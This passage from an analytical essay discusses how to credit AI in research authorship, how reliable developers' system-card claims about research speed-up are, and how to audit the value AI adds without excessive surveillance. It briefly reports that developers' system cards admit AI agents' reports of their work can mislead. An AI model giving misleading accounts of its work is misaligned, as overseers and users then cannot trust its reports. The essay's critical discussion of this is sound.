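At the upper two levels, named people would also take responsibility for specific parts of the work. Caparelli Piochi argues against listing AI as an author at any level, because an AI can't testify in a misconduct investigation, face professional sanctions or respond to critics after publication. But he warns that a ban on AI authorship gives researchers a reason to hide the AI's part unless they can credit it some other way. One study he cites estimated that researchers had used AI in 9% to 16% of 950,000 computer science papers, while fewer than 3% disclosed it.

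The levels are only a proposal, and researchers would choose their own level. The proposal also assumes that an AI's autonomy, its intellectual contribution and the obscurity of its reasoning rise together. Caparelli Piochi's example of a tool, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, suggests otherwise. AlphaFold has no autonomy, but its prediction can be a paper's main finding, and nobody can fully follow how it reached that prediction. A statement of what the AI did would be more informative than the level.

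Mathematicians are already arguing about whether AI should get credit for mathematical work, Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

Each convention can mislead readers who judge contribution by the byline. Under the Leiden rule, a paper whose central idea came from an AI carries only human names, so the byline understates the AI's part unless the text corrects it. A paper signed by Claude leaves out the people who chose the problem and checked the argument, and it also advertises Anthropic's product. OpenAI's practice names an organisation that can answer for errors, but it hides how the work was divided between the company's staff and its models. Checking the proof by computer can't settle the dispute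 over credit, because it only tests whether the proof is correct.

### What AI developers disclose

AI developers publish claims about their own models in system cards. In recent cards, Anthropic and OpenAI admit that agents' reports can mislead, and Anthropic also discusses how much AI speeds up the company's own research.

The evidence on speed-up has often been thin. METR notes that the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 relied on surveys of fewer than 20 people, and that the Mythos card relied on a Slack poll of 130. METR also guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would have taken without AI. If so, their answers measure uplift on new tasks, which Cadillac tasks inflate.

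METR therefore advises developers to ask how much more value people produce, rather than how much faster they work. It also recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work, because managers and researchers are closer to being experts on whether the tools are worth their cost. Finally, it recommends making sure that enough people take part.

The advice about value is sound, but the advice about managers is more of a hypothesis, since METR did not compare managers' answers with measured results. A manager sees what several people deliver, but may have chosen the tool. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed also barely used AI themselves. Productivity researchers with access to company data seem to be safer auditors.

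Another of METR's ideas would discourage people from exaggerating in surveys. Developers could ask people what they would give up to keep AI for a month, then remove access for some of them, chosen at random. People would have a reason to think harder about their answers, and the company could see what happened to the work of those who lost access.

The developer still decides what goes into a system card. METR and others can criticise the figures Anthropic publishes, but they can't recalculate them, because Anthropic keeps most of its internal measures of research speed private.

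### The costs of an audit

An audit of those measures could reveal to competitors which projects a company is working on and how quickly. Financial auditors deal with this problem by reading confidential records and publishing only an opinion. An auditor of AI's value could do the same, and also publish the method and the margin of error. But outsiders could not then redo the analysis the way TFD did with METR's data.

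Who pays the auditor also matters, because one who depends on the vendor for future work may be lenient. If a contract charges per outcome, the buyer and the vendor could choose an auditor together and agree on a fixed fee before anyone sees the results. For the firm with a monthly bill of $990, even a modest fee would exceed anything it could recover. For a firm with a million cases a year at the same price, learning that the AI was responsible for only half of them could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars when it renews the contract.

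Any measure that decides payment will also attract manipulation, just as contributors can inflate a score used to divide credit. A vendor that is paid when customers stop replying has a reason to make human help hard to find. A buyer can limit this by paying less when repeat contacts rise, since discouraging customers tends to close more cases but also makes more customers come back. The auditor's sample must also be unannounced. Saniger allegedly gave investors' orders priority so that Nate's service would look seamless to them. An auditor who placed test orders under a name the company knew would have learned very little about the service other customers received.

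Detailed records mostly burden workers. From a log of every prompt, an employer can see how often someone was stuck, what they didn't know and which ideas they abandoned. *When No One Owns the Judgment* cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used AI widely but kept quiet about it because colleagues might think them lazy or careless. The paper warns that workers who expect to lose credit will turn to private tools outside the logged system. The records would then understate the AI's contribution most where managers punish its use. Letting workers decide what the records include, as *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* partly does with its privacy settings, reduces that fear but also gives them control over the evidence.

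An auditor can measure the value AI adds with less surveillance than this. To compare randomly chosen teams with and without AI, the auditor needs each team's total output, quality and hours, but not anyone's prompts. Individual logs are needed only to determine who did what, and a firm could keep them for a small sample of projects whose members have agreed.
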